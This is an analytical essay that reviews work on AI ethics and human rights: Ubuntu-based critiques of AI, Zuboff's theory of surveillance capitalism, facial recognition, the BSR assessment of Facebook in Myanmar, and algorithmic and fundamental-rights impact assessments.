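Suppose the city fixes all this by replacing arrest records with victims' reports, removing names, requiring ordinary legal grounds for every stop and dealing with complaints promptly. Mhlambi could still object that the system treats people as data points cut off from their community. According to Wright's summary, this weakens both the person and the community. Neighbors might stop trusting the police, or each other, even if none of them had a case that a court would hear. An Ubuntu approach would also have the city ask residents what purpose the forecasts should serve. If burglars favor a dark street, the residents may want streetlights rather than patrol cars.

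Ubuntu adds something, though less than a simple contrast between Western individualism and African community suggests. Under Article 29 of the UDHR, everyone already has duties to the community, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives rights to peoples. Social harmony can also work against those Mhlambi wants to protect. Most residents might welcome heavy patrols if the officers mainly stopped recent migrants, and the migrants would then need rights that their neighbors could not override.

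### The sequel on autonomy

Many AI guidelines tell developers to respect autonomy, by which they mean a person's rational control over their own choices. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), Mhlambi and the philosopher Simona Tiribelli argue that this understanding misses many ways of violating autonomy, especially harms tied to the legacy of colonization.

Tiribelli argues in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* that, in practice, the guidelines often reduce autonomy to privacy controls and the freedom to withdraw consent. But oppression can limit people's options and affect what they think they deserve. For instance, a warehouse worker who accepts a tracking app because there is no other job in town has made a rational choice and given consent. Someone taking a relational view would also ask what would enable the worker to refuse, such as a union or a second employer.

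This argument is better than the one from 2020 because it doesn't require denying anyone's personhood or rejecting Western philosophy as a whole. Tiribelli points out that Western feminists and communitarians have relational theories too, though that also makes Ubuntu less necessary. *Against Relationality* (2023) objects that Abeba Birhane, whose relational ethics of AI resembles Mhlambi's, takes much of her method from the Western sources she blames. If so, relational ethics is less novel, but that isn't a reason to think its view of autonomy is false. Agreement between separate traditions is, if anything, mild evidence for that view.

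Tiribelli's advice to developers is less convincing. Tiribelli rejects "parity models", which make a system perform equally well for different groups, because they leave the underlying injustice in place, and wants developers to use AI to find the sources of bias instead. One of Tiribelli's examples is American hospital software that used patients' past medical costs to judge who needed special care. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated their needs. Predicting illness instead of spending fixes much of that, and requires no view about autonomy. Relational theory does draw attention to why the spending was lower, but the hospital still has to decide today who gets special care.

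### Yilma's critique

Yilma (2025), of the University of Leeds, doubts in *Ethics of AI in Africa* that Ubuntu can guide AI governance at all. Yilma questions whether it has definite principles, whether anyone could apply them to AI, and whether it represents Africa. Yilma argues that the values in the literature, such as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, are generic and not especially African, and that a developer wouldn't know how to build "a person is a person through others" into software. Ubuntu has also meant different things at different times, and that saying became its popular description only in the early 1990s.

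The claim that Ubuntu represents Africa is no stronger. Mhlambi called it "pan-African" in a 2019 Berkman Klein Center talk, *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention*, but Yilma notes that even its strongest supporters, including Mhlambi, tie it to southern Africa. Its influence there is also uncertain. South Africa's 1993 interim constitution mentioned Ubuntu, but the current one doesn't.

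Yilma then looked for Ubuntu in the AI strategies of the five African countries that had published them in English (Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda), and in several continental initiatives. Yilma found it in only one national strategy, Benin's, and only indirectly. The drafters never used the word, but their list of key concepts includes people, the planet, peace and solidarity. They may have had the UN in mind rather than Ubuntu, because the list begins with people, planet, prosperity and peace, which are headings of the UN's 2030 development agenda, in the same order.

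The survey is weaker evidence against Ubuntu than it looks. None of the five countries is on the southern African mainland, where Ubuntu is supposed to be strongest. Yilma partly answers this by pointing out that South Africa led the work on a continental blueprint in 2021, which doesn't mention Ubuntu either. But governments that borrow their ethics from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, are doing just what Mhlambi complains about. We can't tell from their omission of Ubuntu whether it is unsuitable or they never considered it.

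The charge that Ubuntu is vague is harder to answer. A defender could fairly reply that "dignity" and "fairness" are vague too, and that courts and legislatures took decades to work out what they require. But this shows only that Ubuntu could become more precise with similar work.

### Attempts to make it specific

Yilma is too harsh in suggesting that Ubuntu gives developers nothing to use. Mhlambi made eight recommendations, according to Accel AI, and several are specific enough to act on. He proposed that communities own their data as intellectual property, which they could license to platforms and later withdraw. He also proposed that users be able to shape what an algorithm recommends to them, and that the most disenfranchised people take part from the start.

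Mhlambi's proposals don't clearly follow from Ubuntu, and some conflict with it. Licensing data makes it a commodity, which is what he objected to. He also wants companies to fit their recommendations to agreed social ideals, including social cohesion, and a government could use that as an excuse to suppress criticism. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A*, Mhlambi acknowledges that building AI by consensus will always be slow. Few companies would accept this voluntarily while their competitors went faster.

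Arthur Gwagwa, a Carr-Ryan technology fellow for 2026-27, made another attempt with Kazim and Hilliard in 2022. Yilma cites their list of values as an example of vagueness, but they also argue, more usefully, that global data companies exclude African groups whose data is worth little to them, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. A duty of solidarity would presumably require companies to serve these groups even when it doesn't pay, and one could check whether they do. Mhlambi has since founded Bhala, a startup that builds tools for processing African languages.

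International bodies have taken up Ubuntu without making it much clearer. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics includes a value about living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Yilma quotes one of the drafters, Ruttkamp-Bloem, who says the group added the clause to bring in Ubuntu along with Buddhism and Taoism. A clause that fits all three can contain little that is distinctive of any of them. Also in 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked states to consider African values, including Ubuntu, when they govern AI. But in a draft study of April 2025, its experts left African states and stakeholders to work out which values those are.

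The African Union's 2024 strategy also names Ubuntu as a value that future ethics guidelines should respect. Yilma's conclusion that only Benin's strategy reflects Ubuntu is therefore slightly too strong, although the African Union's passing mention doesn't amount to a policy.

### Where Ubuntu changes the analysis

Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), an essay by Anye Nyamnjoh that the University of Cape Town republished, describes a pattern in this literature. Authors set out a problem such as bias, introduce Ubuntu as the communal alternative, and praise care and harmony, but don't show what anyone should do differently. *Beyond the Algorithm* comes close to this pattern with a medical example, in which an AI system recommends the right treatment but ignores the patient's family duties and ability to follow it. Ignoring these is wrong under Ubuntu, but any competent doctor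 would also object to it.

Nyamnjoh thinks consent to data collection is different. As in Risse's insurance example, one person's data affects others, so one person's consent can't justify what a company does with the data. The group has to oversee its use, perhaps by holding the data as a shared resource. This part of Mhlambi's case holds up best because it relies only on the fact that people's data is connected. It doesn't depend on the history of rationality or on a personhood that people can lose. It doesn't depend on Ubuntu in particular either, since Nyamnjoh grants that other relational theories support it.

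The other exception in the essay is the environment. Nyamnjoh discusses work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who use Ubuntu to argue that damaging land also wrongs ancestors and future generations. They argue that companies that leave AI's electronic waste in African countries with weak rules fail in a duty of solidarity, even if they break no law. But they also criticize Ubuntu from an African feminist position, because patriarchal readings of it can marginalize women. Mines and waste sites often displace women who farm nearby, and if only men speak for a village, it may consent to a mine without the women's agreement.

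## Studies of surveillance and of impact assessments

Mhlambi complained that companies turn people's digital selves into commodities, and blamed a theory of personhood. Shoshana Zuboff, the fellowship's co-director, makes a similar complaint but blames a business model.

### Zuboff's argument

Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022) starts with Google in 2000 and 2001, when the company had a popular search engine, restless investors and no good way to make money. Searches left a record of what people typed and clicked, and Google had more of this data than it needed to improve its results. Its data scientists learned to use the surplus to predict which ads a person would click. Advertisers paid well for these predictions, and Google's revenue rose by 3,590% between 2001 and 2004.

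According to Zuboff, competition to make better predictions led companies to collect more data from phones, apps and household devices, mostly without people noticing. The few companies with the most data and computing power came to know a great deal about the public, which knew little about them. She argues that the same competition then led them from predicting behavior to steering it, because a prediction is more reliable if you can nudge people into making it come true.

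Her main example of steering is Facebook's News Feed, the system that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. In 2018 Facebook changed it to favor posts that drew comments and emotional reactions. Zuboff uses leaked company documents and press reports to argue that this rewarded anger and falsehood. Political parties in Poland, for instance, complained that they had started publishing far more negative posts to keep their audience. Facebook's staff proposed several ways to slow the spread of such material, but executives dropped or weakened them, often because the changes would have reduced engagement.

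In the last stage, companies take over decisions that governments would normally make. When health authorities wanted to use phones to trace contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google set the terms on which tracing apps could use their systems. Zuboff sees this as private companies subjugating elected governments. But the terms also stopped those apps from collecting people's locations, which seems at odds with the claim that these companies need to extract all the data they can.

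Zuboff thinks surveillance capitalism and democracy can't coexist because each survives by weakening the other. Secret data collection is profitable only while it is legal, so the companies have to keep laws against it from passing. The loss of privacy and the spread of false information make it harder for citizens to agree on facts and pass laws. Only democracies have the authority to end the business, so they are the main threat to it. Zuboff concludes that governments should abolish secret data collection, since regulating its later effects would leave the cause in place.

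Some of Zuboff's allies disagree with her about the remedy. In *Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center Holds Inaugural Event for 'Surveillance Capitalism' Initiative*, Church and Feng describe a September 2024 exchange between Zuboff and Beeban Kidron, a member of the British House of Lords. Kidron wanted governments to apply rules to the digital world "routinely and ruthlessly". Zuboff replied that the time for regulation had passed and that nobody should compromise with something "categorically immoral".

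This moral argument is better than the claim about coexistence. Several democracies survived decades of child labor, and they were still right to ban it. If secretly taking people's data is a similar wrong, governments should ban it whether or not democracy could survive it.

### How much can companies steer people?

Strong evidence shows that companies collect data on an enormous scale. Zuboff cites the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that ad auctions expose an average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and an average European's 376 times. Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* notes that the US Federal Trade Commission also documented "vast surveillance" of social media users. The European figure is about half the American one. Other differences between the two markets may explain some of the gap, but stricter European privacy law has probably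 helped, which suggests that regulation can work.

The evidence for steering is weaker. Zuboff relies partly on two experiments that Facebook ran on its users. In the first, Bond and colleagues (2012) showed some 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to report voting. They estimated that this produced about 340,000 extra votes. In the second, Kramer and colleagues (2014) hid some happy or sad posts from the feeds of several hundred thousand people. Those who saw fewer happy posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

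The writer Cory Doctorow argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff puts too much faith in tech companies' claims that they can change minds, which they make to sell ads. Doctorow thinks their real power comes from monopoly. A company that handles most of the world's searches decides what people find without manipulating anyone, so he wants governments to break it up. A later experiment supports his doubts about manipulation. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, these users were about as polarized as those who kept the ranked feed.

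The best reply is that such an experiment changes a few people's feeds and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If ranking rewards anger, politicians and publishers will produce more of it, and people will see it whichever feed they use. The Polish parties' complaint is evidence of this. A small effect on tens of millions of people can also exceed the margin in a close election. So steering could do serious damage without anything like mind control. It would still be much weaker than Zuboff suggests when she compares Facebook to a planet-sized Skinner box, the cage in which psychologists train animals with rewards.

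Her evidence on democracy as a whole is the weakest. In Foley Yoder's account of a panel at the center, Zuboff pointed out that 51% of the world's population lived in democracies in 2004 and 28% in 2024, and said "This is causality," though it is a correlation. The numbers match those of V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that stopped classifying India as a democracy in the late 2010s. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so that change accounts for most of the fall. Social media may have contributed to India's decline, but showing this would take a study of India.

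Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist on the same panel, offered the more useful approach of measuring harm. She wants people to monitor algorithms as routinely as pilots monitor an aircraft, and to record who gets hurt and how. This would help with chatbots too. In a later commentary, Zuboff extends the theory to them because Google and OpenAI have announced moves into personalized advertising. A chatbot that earns money from ads gives its maker a reason to learn about users and influence what they buy. Researchers could test for this influence by comparing the chatbot's recommendations with and without advertisers.

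### Facial recognition and the fellows' commentaries

Facial recognition lets governments and companies follow people who aren't using a device. Luís Roberto Barroso, then a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, and a co-author discuss it in a broader survey of AI written for the center. According to Biometric Update's *Study examines the need to balance innovation and privacy in facial recognition*, they think police use carries a very high risk of abuse, especially under authoritarian governments that want to find dissidents. They also warn that many systems make more mistakes with darker-skinned people, which can lead to wrongful arrests.

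These two problems need different remedies. Biometric Update adds that, in the latest tests by the US standards agency NIST, the most accurate algorithms showed very small differences between groups. Better algorithms could therefore reduce wrongful arrests, but they would also make it easier to pick a protester out of a crowd. The paper recommends requiring people's informed consent before their biometric data is used. That works for unlocking a phone but not for a camera in a public square, where the practical choice is whether to let the police run the system at all. The paper reviews existing evidence and law, and its findings on bias come from other people's tests.

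*Notes from the New Frontier of Power* contains several short commentaries by the 2024-25 fellows, with an introduction by Zuboff. In one, Patrick K. Lin predicted that the second Trump administration would use surveillance in more targeted and harmful ways. Lin based this prediction on campaign threats and plans to deregulate AI, and listed tools people could use to protect themselves. Biometric Update has since reported that federal agencies are using facial recognition to monitor protests, so at least part of the prediction looks right.

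Sebastian Smart collected examples of Latin American governments resisting technology companies. Chile has added protection for brain data to its constitution, Mexico has opened antitrust investigations into Google and Amazon, and Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for 40 days for failing to meet legal requirements. Smart chose cases that illustrate resistance, so we can't infer from them how often resistance succeeds. But X did eventually comply in Brazil, which is evidence for Kidron's view that governments can still enforce rules.

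### Facebook in Myanmar

The center's most detailed study of a technology company concerns Facebook in Myanmar. In 2017 the country's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 650,000 of them fled. In 2018 a UN fact-finding mission recommended prosecuting military leaders for genocide and described how officials and prominent Buddhist monks had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Facebook had no staff in Myanmar, but about 20 million of the country's roughly 50 million people used it, and for most of them it was effectively the whole internet.

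Facebook hired BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a business network and consultancy (GNI 2018), to carry out a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), a study of how a company's product or presence affects people's rights. Latonero and Agarwal write that Facebook commissioned the assessment after UN investigators' finding of genocide, but BSR began work in May 2018, before the investigators first published their conclusions that August.

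BSR finished the assessment in September. According to its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR staff read company documents, interviewed Facebook employees and consulted around 60 people on two visits to Myanmar. They ranked possible harms by how many people each could affect, how serious it would be and whether a remedy could undo it. They also considered how likely each harm was, how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much Facebook could do about it.

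Most of the people BSR consulted were more worried about violence than about Facebook deleting too much. They generally thought Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. Some local groups felt Facebook had in effect outsourced the job of finding dangerous posts to them. BSR recommended a public human rights policy, more staff who knew Myanmar, a stricter approach to misinformation that could lead to violence, and preparations for the 2020 election.

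BSR's assessment was more independent than an internal review would have been, but much less so than a regulator's. BSR says it kept editorial control, and Facebook published the whole assessment. But Facebook also paid for it, commented on it before publication, and arranged meetings that BSR's staff took part in on one of the two visits. BSR kept the names of the people it consulted secret for their safety, which was sensible but means outsiders can't judge whether it spoke to the right people. It also warned that the assessment was not an audit and did not judge how well Facebook carried out its policies.

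The most important finding is about Facebook's responsibility for harm. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or merely be linked to it through its products. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help to provide a remedy. One that is merely linked to it should use its influence to reduce the harm but doesn't owe victims a remedy. BSR found that Facebook was merely linked to incitement to violence, because the users who posted it were breaking Facebook's rules, but that it contributed to violations of free expression when it deleted posts by mistake. Strangely, given that the assessment followed a mass atrocity, this made Facebook more responsible for removing too much content than for removing too little.

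Critics have misreported this part. Latonero and Agarwal write that BSR found no contribution to any harm, which overlooks the mistaken deletions. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) claims that BSR never considered direct links, but BSR relied on them throughout. A stronger objection comes from John Ruggie, who wrote the UN Guiding Principles and whom Latonero and Agarwal quote. He thought a company might get a severe case wrong once or twice without contributing to the harm, but that it does contribute if it persistently refuses to make substantial changes. BSR noted that local organizations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, so BSR's conclusion looks wrong by Ruggie's test.

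### What BSR missed

Latonero and Agarwal identify two large omissions. BSR described News Feed as ranked by an algorithm but didn't examine the effects of the ranking. A system that promotes whatever holds people's attention could have shown a monk's false story about the Rohingya to far more readers than a list of recent posts would have. BSR discussed AI at length, but mainly as a way for Facebook to find hate speech. BSR also recommended research into how hate speech spread in Myanmar, which might have led Facebook to examine the ranking system.

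The other omission is the history of the Rohingya. Myanmar's governments had denied them citizenship and restricted their movement, work and education for decades. Latonero and Agarwal think any assessment in Myanmar should start with this history, because under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should put the most severe harms first. BSR mentioned hatred of the Rohingya elsewhere, but its table on discrimination leaves them out, so someone who read only the table could mistake discrimination in Myanmar for a general problem of online harassment.

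In BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, Dunstan Allison-Hope explains that BSR spent little time on the past because it didn't want to repeat what others had already documented and chose to concentrate on protecting people in the future. This would be a good reason to leave out another history of the killings, but it doesn't justify skipping the ranking system, because Facebook was still using it and nobody outside the company could easily study it.

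Latonero and Agarwal show that BSR should have investigated News Feed, but they don't show how much its ranking contributed to the violence. Zuboff's evidence doesn't answer that question either, because the redesign she criticizes came in 2018, after the worst attacks. Measuring the ranking's contribution would require Facebook's records of how many people saw particular posts and why, and an estimate of how many would have seen them in an unranked feed.

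Facebook's response did not settle the question either. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) admitted for the company that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook (2018) reported taking action on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter. This figure means little without an estimate of how much hate speech stayed up and how many people saw it.

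### What Latonero and Agarwal would change

Latonero and Agarwal want companies to assess a country before entering it and to repeat the assessment as the product and the country change. In Myanmar, an early assessment would have found a fragile democracy, a persecuted minority and laws that punished critics of the government. They recommend that computer scientists work alongside human rights experts and that engineers record their decisions for assessors to read. If a company refuses to cooperate, civil society groups could carry out an assessment from outside.

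Assessors should also look for discrimination that an average would hide. Latonero and Agarwal point to a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. Errors were more common for women than for men and for darker than for lighter skin, and they were especially common for darker-skinned women, at up to 35%. An assessor who checked sex and skin color only separately would have underestimated the problem. The same method could reveal, for example, whether a moderation system misses more threats in a minority's language.

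These improvements are sensible, but an early assessment probably would not have changed what Facebook did. Activists from Myanmar traveled to its headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 and compared what was happening on the platform to the radio broadcasts that incited killing in Rwanda. Executives had therefore already heard the warning that an assessment would have contained. This makes Latonero and Agarwal's last recommendation the most important. They think governments may need to require companies to investigate their effects on human rights and act on the results, as France has required of large companies since 2017.

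### Algorithmic impact assessments and new laws

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) usually concerns one automated system, such as software that flags welfare claims for fraud, and often takes place before anyone uses it. Canada's federal government, for example, makes its agencies answer a questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) starts from a list of rights in international law, so assessors shouldn't excuse a serious violation of one person's rights by pointing to savings for everyone else.

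Nonnecke and Dawson (2021), in *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, reviewed how governments and companies used both kinds of assessment, alongside new standards, certificates and compliance software. They found the approach promising but thought nobody had settled what an algorithmic impact assessment should cover or how to do one. They warned that this could perpetuate the harms that assessments are meant to reduce. An agency could, for example, check its fraud software for accuracy, never ask whether wrongly accused families can appeal, and then use the completed assessment to reassure critics. Nonnecke and Dawson closed with priorities for helping assessments, and the governance built around them, fulfill their potential.

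The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain organizations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use many kinds of high-risk AI. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must state whom the system could harm, how humans will oversee it, and what the organization will do if something goes wrong. The requirement was originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027.

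The Council of Europe, a separate organization with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must have ways to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies than with public authorities.

Neither law is aimed at a case like Facebook in Myanmar. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include the ranking of social media posts. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess their ranking systems every year and pay for independent audits, but only for risks inside the EU. A company could comply fully and still know very little about its product's effects in a poor country with a violent government.

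It is also unclear how much good compulsory assessments will do. Latonero and Agarwal studied a single case, in which an established consultancy followed a standard method and missed the ranking system, so their study can't show how often this happens. Nonnecke and Dawson covered more ground, but they reviewed how organizations carry out assessments, which can't establish whether fewer people were hurt as a result. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without assessments, or check whether organizations changed their plans after completing one. The AI Act could make this easier, because organizations will have to report their results to regulators, who could share them with researchers.
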